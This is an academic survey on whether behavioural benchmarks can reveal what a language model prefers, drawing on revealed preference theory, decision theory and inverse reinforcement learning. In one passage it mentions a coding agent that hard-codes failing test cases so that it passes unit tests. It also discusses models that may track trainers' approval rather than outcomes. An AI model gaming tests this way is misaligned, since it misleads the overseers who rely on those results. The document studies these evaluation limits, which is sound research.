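# Whether behavioural evaluation can show what an AI system is choosing between

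## What a benchmark has to assume about a model's options

Researchers mostly study an AI system's preferences by asking it questions with two or more options and counting its answers. A set of questions with a fixed scoring method is called a benchmark. Benchmarks are one kind of behavioural evaluation, which is any test that uses only a system's inputs and its final outputs or actions. Researchers have used answer counts to argue that language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) lean to one side in politics, dislike financial risk, or value some human lives more than others. Each of these arguments depends on what the options were to the system, which the counts don't show.

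Take a single question:

> Option A: ten people are saved.
> Option B: you receive a large sum of money.
> Answer A or B.

This is a forced choice: the model has to name one of the listed options, and no neutral answer is on offer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put pairs drawn from 500 outcomes to models in this format, and *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reuses their template almost word for word. Suppose the model answers "A". Several features of option A could have made the difference:

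- the letter A, which the model may favour whatever stands behind it
- the first place in the list
- the wording, if "people are saved" is a more familiar phrase than the alternative
- the described outcome, ten people alive who would otherwise have died
- approval, since A is the answer that a user, or the people who trained the model, would like to see

A model's answer could plausibly depend on approval because of how developers train it. After the model has learned to predict text, they adjust it towards answers that human raters prefer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that this tuning tends to optimise for the raters' approval. Almost any rater would approve of saving ten people, so a model whose answer depends on the ten lives and a model whose answer depends on approval will both print "A".

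The object of choice is what the chooser selects, under the description that affects its choice. The five entries in the list are candidates because each would explain the same recorded answer. Identifying the object means ruling out all but one of them, under stated assumptions.

### From scores to a letter

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write it as

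$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting that the user of the model can usually choose. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

If the token "A" has a logit of 3 and "B" a logit of 1, then at temperature 1 the model is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely to produce "A" as "B". About seven of every eight draws that produce either letter will be "A". At temperature 0.5 the ratio is $e^4$, or about 55, and as the temperature approaches zero, the model always produces the highest-scoring token. "The model answers A" can therefore describe a tendency or a certainty, depending partly on the temperature the researcher chose.

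The formula gives the offered options no special status, so "A" and "B" compete with every other token, including the "I" that begins "I don't have personal preferences". Someone has to write a rule that turns the output into a recorded choice. That rule introduces the first assumption in the chain, which is that the token it reads is the model's answer.

That assumption can fail in silly ways. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a rule for reading answers to multiple-choice knowledge tests. A program strips spaces, leading punctuation and bullet marks, then takes the first character of the first non-empty line if it is a valid answer letter. Otherwise, it scans the lines from the end for a letter standing alone. Applied to the question about the ten people, this rule would record "A hard question, but I'd take the money" as a choice to save them, because it starts with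 A, and "Both matter" as a choice to take the money, because it starts with B.

A common shortcut is to read only the probabilities of the first token and ignore the text of the reply. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, object that this assumes the model starts its reply with its answer. The reply "A possible answer could be C", for example, starts with a valid option letter but points to another. They tested eight open models with and without a short prefix, such as "my answer is:", that begins the model's reply. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects, the prefix raised the measured accuracy of Gemma-2-9B from 33.9% to 72.1% with no change to the model's weights. For Qwen-2-7B, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.1%, so the size of the problem depends on the model,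 and a researcher can't know it without checking.

Some of the probability may also fall on neither letter. Suppose "A" gets 6%, "B" gets 2%, and the other 92% goes to tokens that begin a refusal or a discussion. Many scoring methods divide by the total for the valid letters, which turns 6% into 75%. The researcher then records a fairly strong choice of A from a model that would nearly always have written something else. This is a problem if the discarded 92% had any bearing on the preference, as a refusal to compare lives with money plausibly does.

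Other ways of reading the answer also have problems. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) recounts that the option with the highest first-token probability frequently differs from the answer the model then writes, more so in models that follow instructions poorly. An evaluator can instead ignore the option letters and score the probability of each option's text, adjusted for length. But this again favours options with familiar wording, since familiar phrases are more probable.

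### From a letter to a value

When a model answers "A", a researcher who reports that it chose to save ten people has to assume that the letter served only as a name for that outcome. The standard safeguard is counterbalancing, which means asking each question with the options in both orders and pooling the answers. Mazeika and colleagues do this, mostly with ten samples per prompt at temperature 1. A model that answers "A" whichever order the options are in then comes out at 50–50, which they interpret as indifference.

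*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) handles the same problem by randomising the order and estimating the bias. In a model of this type (Bradley–Terry, also used for ranking chess players) each option $i$ gets a number $\beta_i$, and the probability that the system picks option $i$ when it stands first, against option $j$, is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j+\alpha)}}$$

The intercept $\alpha$ captures the system's tendency to pick whichever option comes first. If two options are equally attractive and $\alpha=1$, the system picks the first one 73% of the time. Several of the models tested had large position biases, which the analysis factored out. Subtracting one constant works only if the bias is about the same for every pair. It also doesn't distinguish the effect of position from the effect of the label, because the first option is always labelled A. Separating the two requires a further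 change, such as printing option B above option A.

The numbers $\beta_i$ form a utility model, with one number per option, fitted so that higher numbers predict being chosen. Reading them as preferences assumes, among other things, that the model has preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) relaxes this assumption by adding "Equal" and "Depends" to a set of moral dilemmas and reporting how often models choose them. Khan and colleagues make the stronger claim that high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* do not replicate once models are allowed to indicate indifference.

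Another assumption is that a model's hypothetical choices resemble the ones it would make if they had real consequences. The money in option B, for example, will never be paid. *AI Revealed Preferences* makes the choice less hypothetical by having the model carry out whichever task it picks, and on that basis uses the economists' term "revealed preferences", meaning preferences inferred from actual choices.

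Buchanan and Foster propose a more direct approach. Softmax sampling is mathematically the same as adding Gumbel noise, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and taking the largest total. Economists use the same structure, called the random utility model, to describe people's choices. They have to infer people's utilities, but anyone can read the logits of an open model.

The equivalence is exact, but it holds for every token a language model emits, including the next word of a recipe. To get from logits to preferences, Buchanan and Foster also assume that each logit is a rescaled utility, $u_i = \kappa V_i + \zeta$, where $\kappa$ is positive and $\zeta$ is the same for all tokens in a given prompt. The index $i$ refers to a token, which on their menus is an option's label. A label's score need not be the value of the option it labels, and they test for this. Models reliably rejected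 investments that were worse in every respect, but moving an option within the menu could change the value a model assigned to it.

In the last step, the researcher generalises from "prefers ten people saved to a large sum" to "values lives over money". This assumes that the preference holds for other sums, other numbers of people and other ways of describing them. In their work on cultural values, Khan and colleagues use "extrapolability" for a similar assumption, that a narrow set of issues predicts the rest. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes a more basic disagreement in the literature over whether a model has stable values of its own or values that shift with the setup.

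It is also unclear how finely to describe what the model chose. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a mouse that runs through a maze towards some cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and the run is consistent with all three. They generalise this to the problem of distinguishing a goal described by propositions $p_1,\dots,p_n$ from one that adds $p_{n+1}$.

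"The described outcome" is ambiguous in the same way. A model that answers "A" might be choosing the survival of these ten people, a lower death toll, or the option in which it gets nothing for itself. If it is choosing the option in which it gets nothing, it should still answer "A" when option A reads "a parrot is fed". It also isn't obvious whether "you" in option B refers to the model, the assistant character it plays, or an imagined human reader.

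Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, separates performance claims from construct claims. "It printed A in 92 of 100 runs" would be a performance claim, while "It values lives over money" is a construct claim and needs its own evidence.

### Agreement on a test and agreement on every input

Process-level evidence is evidence about the generating process, meaning the computation that produces an output and the training and prompt that shaped it. It includes the model's written reasoning, its internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), experiments that alter the reasoning or activations, and the model's training history. Behavioural evaluation uses none of this evidence. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) calls two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if their processes also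 match on seven features that can be measured in people and machines.

Konigsberg argues that behavioural evaluation cannot, even in principle, distinguish mechanisms that produce the same outputs, but his main illustration doesn't quite support him. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence to grade-school maths problems, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and other models fell, in some conditions by more than 20 percentage points. He takes this as a sign that the models had matched the problems to memorised ones, and he counts the experiment as process-level evidence. But the researchers only changed the inputs and looked at the answers, so the experiment is a behavioural evaluation by the definition above. It is a good one because it exposed something the original benchmark had missed.

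"The same outputs" can mean that two systems agree on every item of a particular test, or that they agree on every possible input.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, defines the weaker relation exactly. A testing procedure can reach only a finite set of interactions. Two hypotheses about a system are behaviourally equivalent under that procedure if they assign the same probabilities to all the data it could yield. Their predictions may still differ for interactions outside the set, and taking more samples of the same questions won't reveal the difference. Even a large benchmark covers few of the possible interactions. For example, 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, without counting variations in order or phrasing, and Mazeika and colleagues query only some of those pairs.

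*Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, gives a simple example. Two coding agents fix a bug and pass every unit test, but one has hard-coded the failing cases while the other has repaired the algorithm. The two programs will probably give different results on a new case.

When systems agree only on a particular test, researchers can sometimes tell them apart with another test, one where two candidate objects would lead to different choices. In the question about the ten people, swapping the outcomes shows whether the model is choosing by the outcome or by the letter or first place, and a paraphrase helps check whether the wording matters. To separate the outcome from the user's approval, the researcher can add that the user would be delighted to see the model take the money. A model that follows the user's approval should then switch to "B", but one that follows what its trainers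 would approve of might not, and would need a different test.

If two systems respond identically to every possible input, no behavioural test can tell them apart. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a system that merely looks up its replies in a table listing a suitable reply to every possible input. No conversation could distinguish it from the intelligent system whose replies it copies.

In a version closer to the running example, one model computes which option leaves more people alive and another computes which option its trainers would approve of, yet they give the same answer to every question anyone could write. Real language models are unlikely to match so perfectly, but the case tests whether a difference in process alone could make their preferences different. Some philosophers would say it could not. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing AI consciousness, describes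 a "shallow functionalism" on which mental states depend only on behaviour. On that view, the two models have the same preferences, and looking inside them could not show otherwise.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that researchers who use process-level evidence, such as a network's activations, to search for a goal still have to decide which description of the goal they are searching for, just as the observer of the mouse does.

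The evidence has three questions to answer:

1. What do the people who build benchmarks infer from a recorded answer, and which of these assumptions have they tested?
2. Can identical outputs express different preferences when different processes produce them, and does it matter whether the outputs are identical on one test or on every input?
3. When does fixing the object of choice take process-level evidence, and when would a better behavioural test be enough?

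## Philosophical arguments about what an agent chooses between

Many economists connect choices to preferences through revealed preference theory, which holds that a person who would choose X when Y is available thereby prefers X to Y. If her choices are consistent enough, an economist can give each option a number so that she always picks the available option with the highest number. The theory treats those numbers as her utilities.

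Paul Samuelson started revealed preference theory in 1938 because economists had no accepted way to measure utility and he wanted to do without it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts how the theory eventually produced methods for calculating utilities from choices. Beck separates this research programme from two claims that its supporters often add: that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. A researcher can use these methods to fit a utility model to a language model's answers without accepting either claim.

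The theory does exclude some behaviour. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, Dietrich and List (2016) imagine someone who takes the apple from a bowl that also holds a banana and a coconut, but takes the banana when the coconut is gone. No ranking of the three fruits fits both choices, because the first implies that the apple ranks at least as high as the banana and the second implies that it ranks strictly lower. But the choices conflict only if the apple counts as the same option in both cases.

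### The apple and the banana

In *Objects of revealed preference*, the philosopher Schwarz asks what your choice of an apple over a banana shows about your preferences. You may like apples better, you may have wanted to leave the banana for him, or you may prefer to take whatever is on the left, where the apple happened to be. Some language models also tend to choose the option on the left.

Suppose the fruits have swapped places the next day and you take the banana. An economist who describes the options as fruits sees you choose the apple over the banana and then the banana over the apple, and concludes that you are indifferent or inconsistent. An economist who describes them by place sees you make the same choice twice.

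Economists usually deal with this by limiting what people can care about. They describe options as bundles of goods, so a person can prefer an apple to a banana but cannot care where the apple lies or what is left for others. Schwarz objects that people do care about such things, so the resulting utilities misrepresent them. In a well-known example from Amartya Sen, a polite dinner guest never takes the largest slice of cake. She takes the medium slice when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice when offered only the medium and the small. She follows a consistent rule, but no ranking of the slices fits her choices, so under the theory she counts as someone who chooses erratically.

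The obvious repair is to describe the options in more detail. Her option becomes "the medium slice when a larger one is on the plate", and yours becomes "an apple, on the left, with a banana left over for Wolfgang". An economist who doesn't want to decide in advance what matters to you has no obvious place to stop adding detail. Schwarz's example is taking an apple on a Monday afternoon in Paris when the alternative is a banana. Twenty yes-or-no features of the occasion give 1,048,576 versions of "taking the apple", and you will probably never face most of them, let alone face one twice.

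At that point the method stops working, because finding a pattern in someone's choices requires the same option to appear in more than one choice. Dietrich and List prove that any behaviour fits some preference relation if each option $x$ is replaced with the pair $(x, K)$, meaning "$x$, chosen from menu $K$". Each pair belongs to exactly one menu, so no two choices can conflict. This applies to the person with the coconut, and it would apply to someone who picked fruit by rolling dice. The hypothesis that someone chooses by a preference can therefore be tested only together with a hypothesis about what their options are.

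An observer who describes an agent's options coarsely is already assuming what the agent cares about, but very fine descriptions make it impossible to find out. Schwarz says he knows of no good solution. The useful descriptions lie somewhere in between, and the observer can't identify one from the agent's choices alone, because they need a description to tell whether two choices are repeats.

Counterbalancing depends on a description of this intermediate kind. Mazeika and colleagues count a pair of outcomes as the same pair in either order, so a model that always answers "A" is scored as indifferent. An observer who described the options by label would record an extremely strong preference from the same data. Most people who run these benchmarks want to know about outcomes rather than labels, so their description is sensible, but they chose it before they saw any answers.

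### Options and uncertainty

A description of a choice can also be wrong because the chooser is mistaken about the facts. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it to be avocado cream. An economist who recorded a preference for wasabi would be bad at predicting what Sam eats next. The philosopher Daniel Hausman concludes from such cases that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. But people are often unsure of the facts rather than mistaken about them, which makes it harder to say what they are choosing.

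Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, takes the case of a walker who finds a shrub and considers eating a berry. The berry is in fact a blueberry, but for all the walker knows it could be a poisonous tutsan berry. On the standard theory, she should choose the option with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(X) = \sum_O U(O)\,Cr(O \mid X)$$

where $O$ runs over the possible outcomes, $U(O)$ is how good each one is for her, and $Cr(O \mid X)$ is her credence (her degree of belief) that it happens, given that she does $X$. Say that a blueberry is worth 10 to her, poisoning −100 and walking on 0, and that she is 80% confident that the shrub is safe. If the option is "eat a blueberry", the chance of poisoning is zero by definition and the option is worth 10. If it is "eat a berry from this shrub", it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The first description would have her eat the berry although,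 by her own lights, she clearly shouldn't.

An option must therefore not contain facts of which the agent is unsure. It also can't be too vague. "Eat something" contains no risky assumption about the berry, but it fails to distinguish the berry from the cracker in her bag. Schwarz proposes three conditions on how options relate to the acts a person can perform:

- **Ability:** a proposition is an option only if some decision available to the agent would make it true. A hiker at a fork can't have the option of lifting off into the sky, however much she would like it.
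- **Cover:** for anything the agent can make true, there is an option that would bring it about if she chose it. A list for the hiker that has "turn left" on it and omits "turn right" is incomplete.
- **Maximality:** no other option entails it. If raising the left hand and raising the right hand are options, "raise a hand" is not a further one.

These conditions are reasonable, but Cover requires more detailed options than an agent's uncertainty allows. Schwarz illustrates the conflict with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle. The marksman controls his posture so finely that he is in effect choosing among thousands of joint positions, and Cover requires a separate option for each. On standard models of deliberation, he should also become certain of an option just by deciding on it. But he couldn't name thousands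 of different things he can do with his joints, and he couldn't be certain of having done any of them. Treating the options as mental acts, such as "trying" or "deciding" to aim in a certain way, doesn't help much, since he couldn't name thousands of those either.

Schwarz's solution starts from a robot whose control program can send a command, $L$, that normally moves it left, though on a slippery floor it may stay put. He suggests that the robot should assign probabilities to a special item, $L^*$, which stands for the command and describes nothing about the world. The robot learns from experience that $L^*$ leads to a move left with a probability of, say, 80%, and it revises that figure when the floor is wet. When it decides, it becomes certain only of $L^*$. Schwarz thinks we should model people the same way. On this model, the marksman has thousands of such items, each with its own learned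 connections to where the bullet goes, and none of them has to be a description he could give.

Schwarz accepts the drawback that nobody has stable preferences among tags. Someone disposed to say "yes" to a piece of cake will say "no" to a saucer of mud, so it makes no sense to ask whether she prefers "yes" to "no" in general. To infer a preference from her answer, an observer has to know what she expected each answer to lead to.

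Like "yes", the letter "A" in a forced choice has no content of its own, and the prompt connects it with ten people being saved. An evaluator who records that a model chose to save them assumes that the model made that connection and was nearly certain of it. If the model gave some weight to the possibility that the question was a test of its manners, the option it chose was a gamble between two situations, and the evaluator recorded only one of them.

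A conference abstract, *Options as mentalia*, goes further and argues that options are mental representations of courses of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible. Someone picking a restaurant isn't choosing among all the restaurants in town, because she hasn't heard of most of them, and a painter deciding what to paint chooses among pictures that don't exist yet. If this is right, a list of alternatives doesn't show what the chooser had in mind. The abstract is too brief to explain how anyone could find out what the options were, and its definition would be hard to apply to a system that may not represent courses of behaviour at all. But it identifies an assumption that is very easy to miss in forced choices, that the chooser considered both of the listed options and nothing else.

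### Bundles of properties

Dietrich and List have a more constructive answer to the problem of description. They treat the option as a bundle of properties, only some of which matter to the agent. Their word for those is "motivationally salient". In a context $K$, an agent perceives option $x$ as

$$x_K = P(x,K) \cap M(K)$$

where $P(x,K)$ is the set of all the properties that $x$ has in that context, out of a list the researcher has drawn up, and $M(K)$ is the set of properties that matter to the agent there. The agent then picks the option whose perceived bundle ranks highest. Some properties belong to the option itself, such as being a big fruit. Others depend on the rest of the menu, such as being the last apple in the bowl, and this lets the theory make sense of the guest with the cake.

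Two of their characters, Bonnie and Pauline, choose fruit by different rules. Bonnie always takes the largest. Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind, and considers size only after that. From a bowl of two big bananas and a small apple, both take a banana, so an observer can't tell them apart. From a bowl of two small apples and one big banana, Bonnie takes the banana and Pauline takes an apple. The second bowl is a discriminating test, meaning one where two candidate accounts of what the agent is choosing between predict different choices.

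If a man chooses a large blue T-shirt over a small white one, an observer can't tell whether he cares about size, colour or both. To infer which properties matter, Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, look for choices between bundles that differ as little as possible, such as a large white shirt and a small white one, in contexts that are otherwise alike. Their main theorem about such inferences also requires that, whenever two bundles appear together on some menu, there is a menu with only those two. Forced-choice benchmarks easily meet this second requirement. The first is harder to meet, because options that differ in just one respect aren't always available.

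Dietrich and List show how their rule can fail with the example of a voter who backs the experienced candidate in one election and the young candidate in the next. If every experienced candidate is old and every inexperienced one is young, we can't tell from his votes whether he liked experience the first time or disliked youth. In the model their rule derives from his choices, he cares about both properties in both elections, and the model fails to reproduce his votes. The properties "saves ten lives" and "is the answer the trainers would approve of" are almost as closely tied. A researcher can separate them only by writing questions in which an option has one property but not the other, and it takes some ingenuity to do that without making the question strange.

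Dietrich and List also prove that for every model with shifting motives, there is a model with constant motives that makes exactly the same choices. In their example, Coco takes any fruit at random unless there is chocolate in the bowl, in which case the smell makes him hungry and he takes the largest fruit. The natural explanation is that chocolate changes what he cares about, but a fixed concern for a fruit's size in the presence of chocolate fits his choices equally well. Similarly, a language model's answers to a fixed set of questions can't settle whether its values are stable or shift with the setup, unless researchers also restrict which properties can count as things it values. Computer scientists have proved related impossibility results about inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour.

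The difference between the twins matters in practice because they may still lead to different predictions about new situations. Dietrich and List suggest three ways to choose between them: prefer the simpler model, credit the agent only with concerns that make an observable difference to its choices, or use evidence other than choices, such as verbal reports or brain data. Simplicity is not a safe guide to how a mind works. They also admit that the theory depends entirely on the researcher's initial list of properties. If the list includes properties as specific as "being this apple in this bowl", the theory fits any behaviour, for the same reason that Schwarz's very fine descriptions do. The theory makes progress by turning the choice of description into an explicit hypothesis, but it doesn't supply that hypothesis.

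### One box or two

In the cases so far, the agent might care about different things. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the agent cares only about money, but there is still a question about what it is choosing.

A clear box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone, or both. Yesterday a predictor put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. She is right 99% of the time, whichever you choose.

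Evidential decision theory uses the formula from the walker and the berry. It rates an act by how good the news would be that you had performed it:

$$EU(\text{one box}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$

$$EU(\text{both}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}000 = 11{,}000$$

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about, and the money is already in the box or not. If $p$ is your credence that it is there, taking one box is worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both, which is worth \$1,000 more whatever $p$ is.

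Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. It treats the agent as a decision function, a procedure that takes a situation and returns an act. The predictor made her forecast by working out what that function would return. If it returns "one box", there is a 99% probability that she forecast "one box" and the box is full. The expected values are again 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for two.

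If an agent believes the setup of Newcomb's problem and wants money, an observer who sees it take one box can rule out causal decision theory. The agent may have chosen an act because it was evidence of a good outcome, or it may have chosen the output of a function on which the predictor's forecast also depended. In this problem, both possibilities lead to the same act through the same arithmetic, so repeating it would not show which one is correct.

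Other problems do separate evidential agents from functional ones. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor filled the large one only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. Once an evidential agent sees the million, its choice tells it nothing more about what the boxes contain. One box is worth $1,000,000 and both are worth $1,001,000, so it takes both. A functional agent asks what its decision function should output when it sees a full box. If the output is "both", the predictor will have foreseen this 99% of the time and left the box empty, for an average of $11,000. If the output is "one box", the average is about $990,000, so the functional agent leaves the $1,000.

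The XOR blackmail problem also separates them, but this time the functional agent is the one that keeps its money. There is a 1% chance that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. You receive a letter asking for $1,000 from an honest and perfect predictor who knows whether your house has termites. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true: you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay.

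If you pay, it follows that you have no termites, and you lose $1,000. If you refuse, it follows that you have termites, and you lose $1,000,000. An evidential agent pays because paying is much better news, even though it doesn't remove any termites. A functional agent reasons that its house has a 1% chance of termites whatever its function outputs, for an expected loss of $10,000. If the function outputs "pay", the letter arrives in the 99% of cases without termites, which adds $990 to the expected loss, so the agent refuses.

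| Problem | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Transparent boxes, million visible | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
| XOR blackmail | pays | refuses | refuses |

No two columns are the same, so the original problem and either of the others are enough to distinguish the three theories by behaviour alone. Behavioural tests succeed here because theorists had worked out in detail what behaviour to expect for each candidate object of choice.

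The success is also limited, because a discriminating test generally rules out only the candidates that someone has thought of. An agent might leave the visible $1,000 out of politeness. It might also follow a variant of evidential decision theory and choose a policy as if it hadn't yet looked in the boxes or opened the letter. That agent leaves the $1,000 and refuses to pay, just as an agent following functional decision theory does, so separating the two would require another problem.

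### When all behaviour agrees

If two systems respond identically to every input, there may be no further problem. Whether they could still differ in what they are choosing between depends on what a preference is.

Block's lookup table, described in 1981, is the classic argument that the process behind a system's behaviour matters. Suppose a conversation test lasts an hour. Two people could type only finitely many conversations in that time, so a team of programmers could in principle list all those in which the second speaker replies sensibly. At each turn, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints its next line. The machine will pass the test, but Block thinks it has no intelligence of its own, since any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well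 as on which answers it produces.

Nobody could build the table, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives about $10^{470}$ sequences of 100 words, and the observable universe has only around $10^{80}$ atoms. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be possible in principle. He seems right about that claim, but relying on a machine nobody could build makes his argument a poor guide to the systems people will ever evaluate.

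The argument extends fairly naturally to preferences. If the machine prints "A" in response to the question about the ten people, it does so because a programmer wrote "A" in that row, and any wish that the ten should live was the programmer's. But this shows at most that some processes yield no preference. The harder case is the pair of models that agree on every input, although one counts lives and the other tracks its trainers' approval. The table example doesn't show that these two have different preferences, so a further argument is needed.

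Konigsberg's *Beyond Behavior* doesn't provide it either. His claim that behaviour can't distinguish such mechanisms is true if their outputs agree on every input. But behaviour then hides a difference in preference only if the different mechanisms amount to different preferences, which defenders of revealed preference theory deny.

Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, offers a careful defence of this kind, using her own breakfast as the example. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available each time. Her flatmate explains that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. A formal model can't use "drinks coffee" and "drinks tea" as the outcomes, since she would then strictly prefer each to the other. Its outcomes must include the meeting, the caffeine, the quality of the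 tea, whether the milk is running out, and anything else that might change her choice.

Thoma argues that people seldom form attitudes to anything as detailed as the options in the formal model. If a person likes coffee and wants to stay calm, these two ordinary attitudes explain what she does. On this view, the preferences in the model are best understood as a summary of her choices, with no claim about what goes on in her mind. This also keeps the theory general. Economists have applied it to rats and pigeons without having to settle how these animals decide. Mentalists, who hold the opposing view, say that preferences are mental states that cause choices, and that a summary of someone's choices can't explain those choices.

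Thoma concedes to the mentalists that the description of the options has to be consistent with what the agent believes about them. Schwarz doubts that this is enough. Suppose you know that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but you have them the wrong way round, and you take the petrol. Describing the options as water and petrol is consistent with your beliefs in an obvious sense, but nobody should conclude that you prefer petrol. Thoma also holds that the description should include any perceived feature whose presence or absence would change the agent's choice. Beck objects that those are exactly the features the agent's motives respond to, so an economist who follows this rule is using information about motives without calling it that.

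Beck's objection is weaker than it looks, because an observer can find out which features change a choice by varying them one at a time, without a theory of motives. But the objection does show that describing the options and discovering what the agent cares about are largely the same task.

On Thoma's view, the two models that agree on every input have the same preferences in the technical sense. They might still differ in the ordinary attitudes, such as liking coffee, that she thinks explain choices. The claim that a model values lives over money is about such an attitude. Her defence therefore supports reporting a model's utilities as a summary of its answers, but not inferring from them what the model values.

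Beck prefers functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, and uses Thoma's breakfast example to show what it adds. If an observer sees her only on days without meetings, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea summarises her observed choices perfectly. But it is false as a claim about the mechanism that produces them, because that mechanism would respond to a meeting. People who use benchmarks are in the observer's position, since benchmarks sample some situations and their users want to know about others.

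But functionalism doesn't clearly settle the case of total agreement. Beck says that assigning preferences and beliefs commits us to the existence of a mechanism that can generate all the choices they imply. Block's table could also generate them. A functionalist can exclude the table by requiring the right connections among internal states, and the same requirement might distinguish the model that counts lives from the one that tracks approval. How much internal structure to require is a decision about the concept of preference, which experiments can't settle.

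Even so, an experiment could distinguish the two models. Suppose a researcher alters the part of each network that estimates what the trainers would approve of, but leaves the question unchanged. The model that tracks approval may now answer "B", while the one that counts lives still answers "A". Someone who holds that the models had the same preferences until then can accept this result, but would have needed to look inside the models to predict it.

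## Formal results on how far behaviour determines preferences

A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if, under stated assumptions, only one value of it could have produced the data. It is partly identifiable if the data rule out some values but leave more than one. More data of the same kind won't remove this ambiguity, because both definitions already assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every answer.

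Utility models have a harmless ambiguity of this sort. In the Bradley–Terry model, adding 5 to every option's number changes no prediction, so the choices identify only the differences between the numbers. Adding 5 doesn't change the ranking, which is what most researchers care about, but other ambiguities can reverse it.

### Planners and rewards

Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. The observer knows an agent's policy, the rule that gives its action in every situation, and tries to infer a reward function, which gives a number to each action in each situation. Most methods assume that the agent acts to maximise reward, perhaps with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption, since people's mistakes are often systematic.

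"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes an agent as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is its reward function and $p$ is its planner, a procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. The paper's first theorem shows that any reward function can fit any behaviour, because for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that ignores its input and always returns $\pi$.

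Suppose that a model always saves the ten people and never takes the money, whatever the order or wording. At least three pairs are compatible with this policy:

| Pair | Reward for saving | Reward for the money | Planner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser of $R$ | 1 | 0 | take the highest reward | save |
| Minimiser of $-R$ | −1 | 0 | take the lowest reward | save |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | save, whatever the rewards | save |

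Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy and how the environment works. The three agents act the same way on every input, so no behavioural test can tell them apart.

The minimiser of $-R$ differs from a maximiser of $R$ if it has separate parts for storing rewards and acting on them. An engineer who copied its stored rewards into a new system with an ordinary planner would get a system that takes the money. If the minimiser has no such separate parts, the difference may be only notational.

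The difference also matters to anyone acting on the agent's behalf. A helper who can't tell $R$ from $-R$ can do no better than toss a coin between the ten people and the money, which loses, on average, half of the one point at stake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that, for any policy the helper follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss.

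Biases raise the same problem in a more plausible form than a model that minimises its own rewards. Suppose a model prints "A" whichever order the two outcomes appear in. It may have an efficient planner and a reward for printing "A". It may be indifferent between the outcomes and have a planner biased towards the letter A. Or it may care a great deal about the ten people but have a planner whose bias towards A is strong enough to outweigh that preference. Counterbalancing, as Mazeika and colleagues use it, records indifference in all three cases.

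The model in *AI Revealed Preferences* itself combines a reward function, given by the numbers $\beta_i$, with a planner, which includes the position bias $\alpha$. The data can show how strongly the position and the option each affect the choice, but the researcher decides to call one effect a bias and the other a preference.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner–reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue that choosing the simplest pair won't identify the right one.

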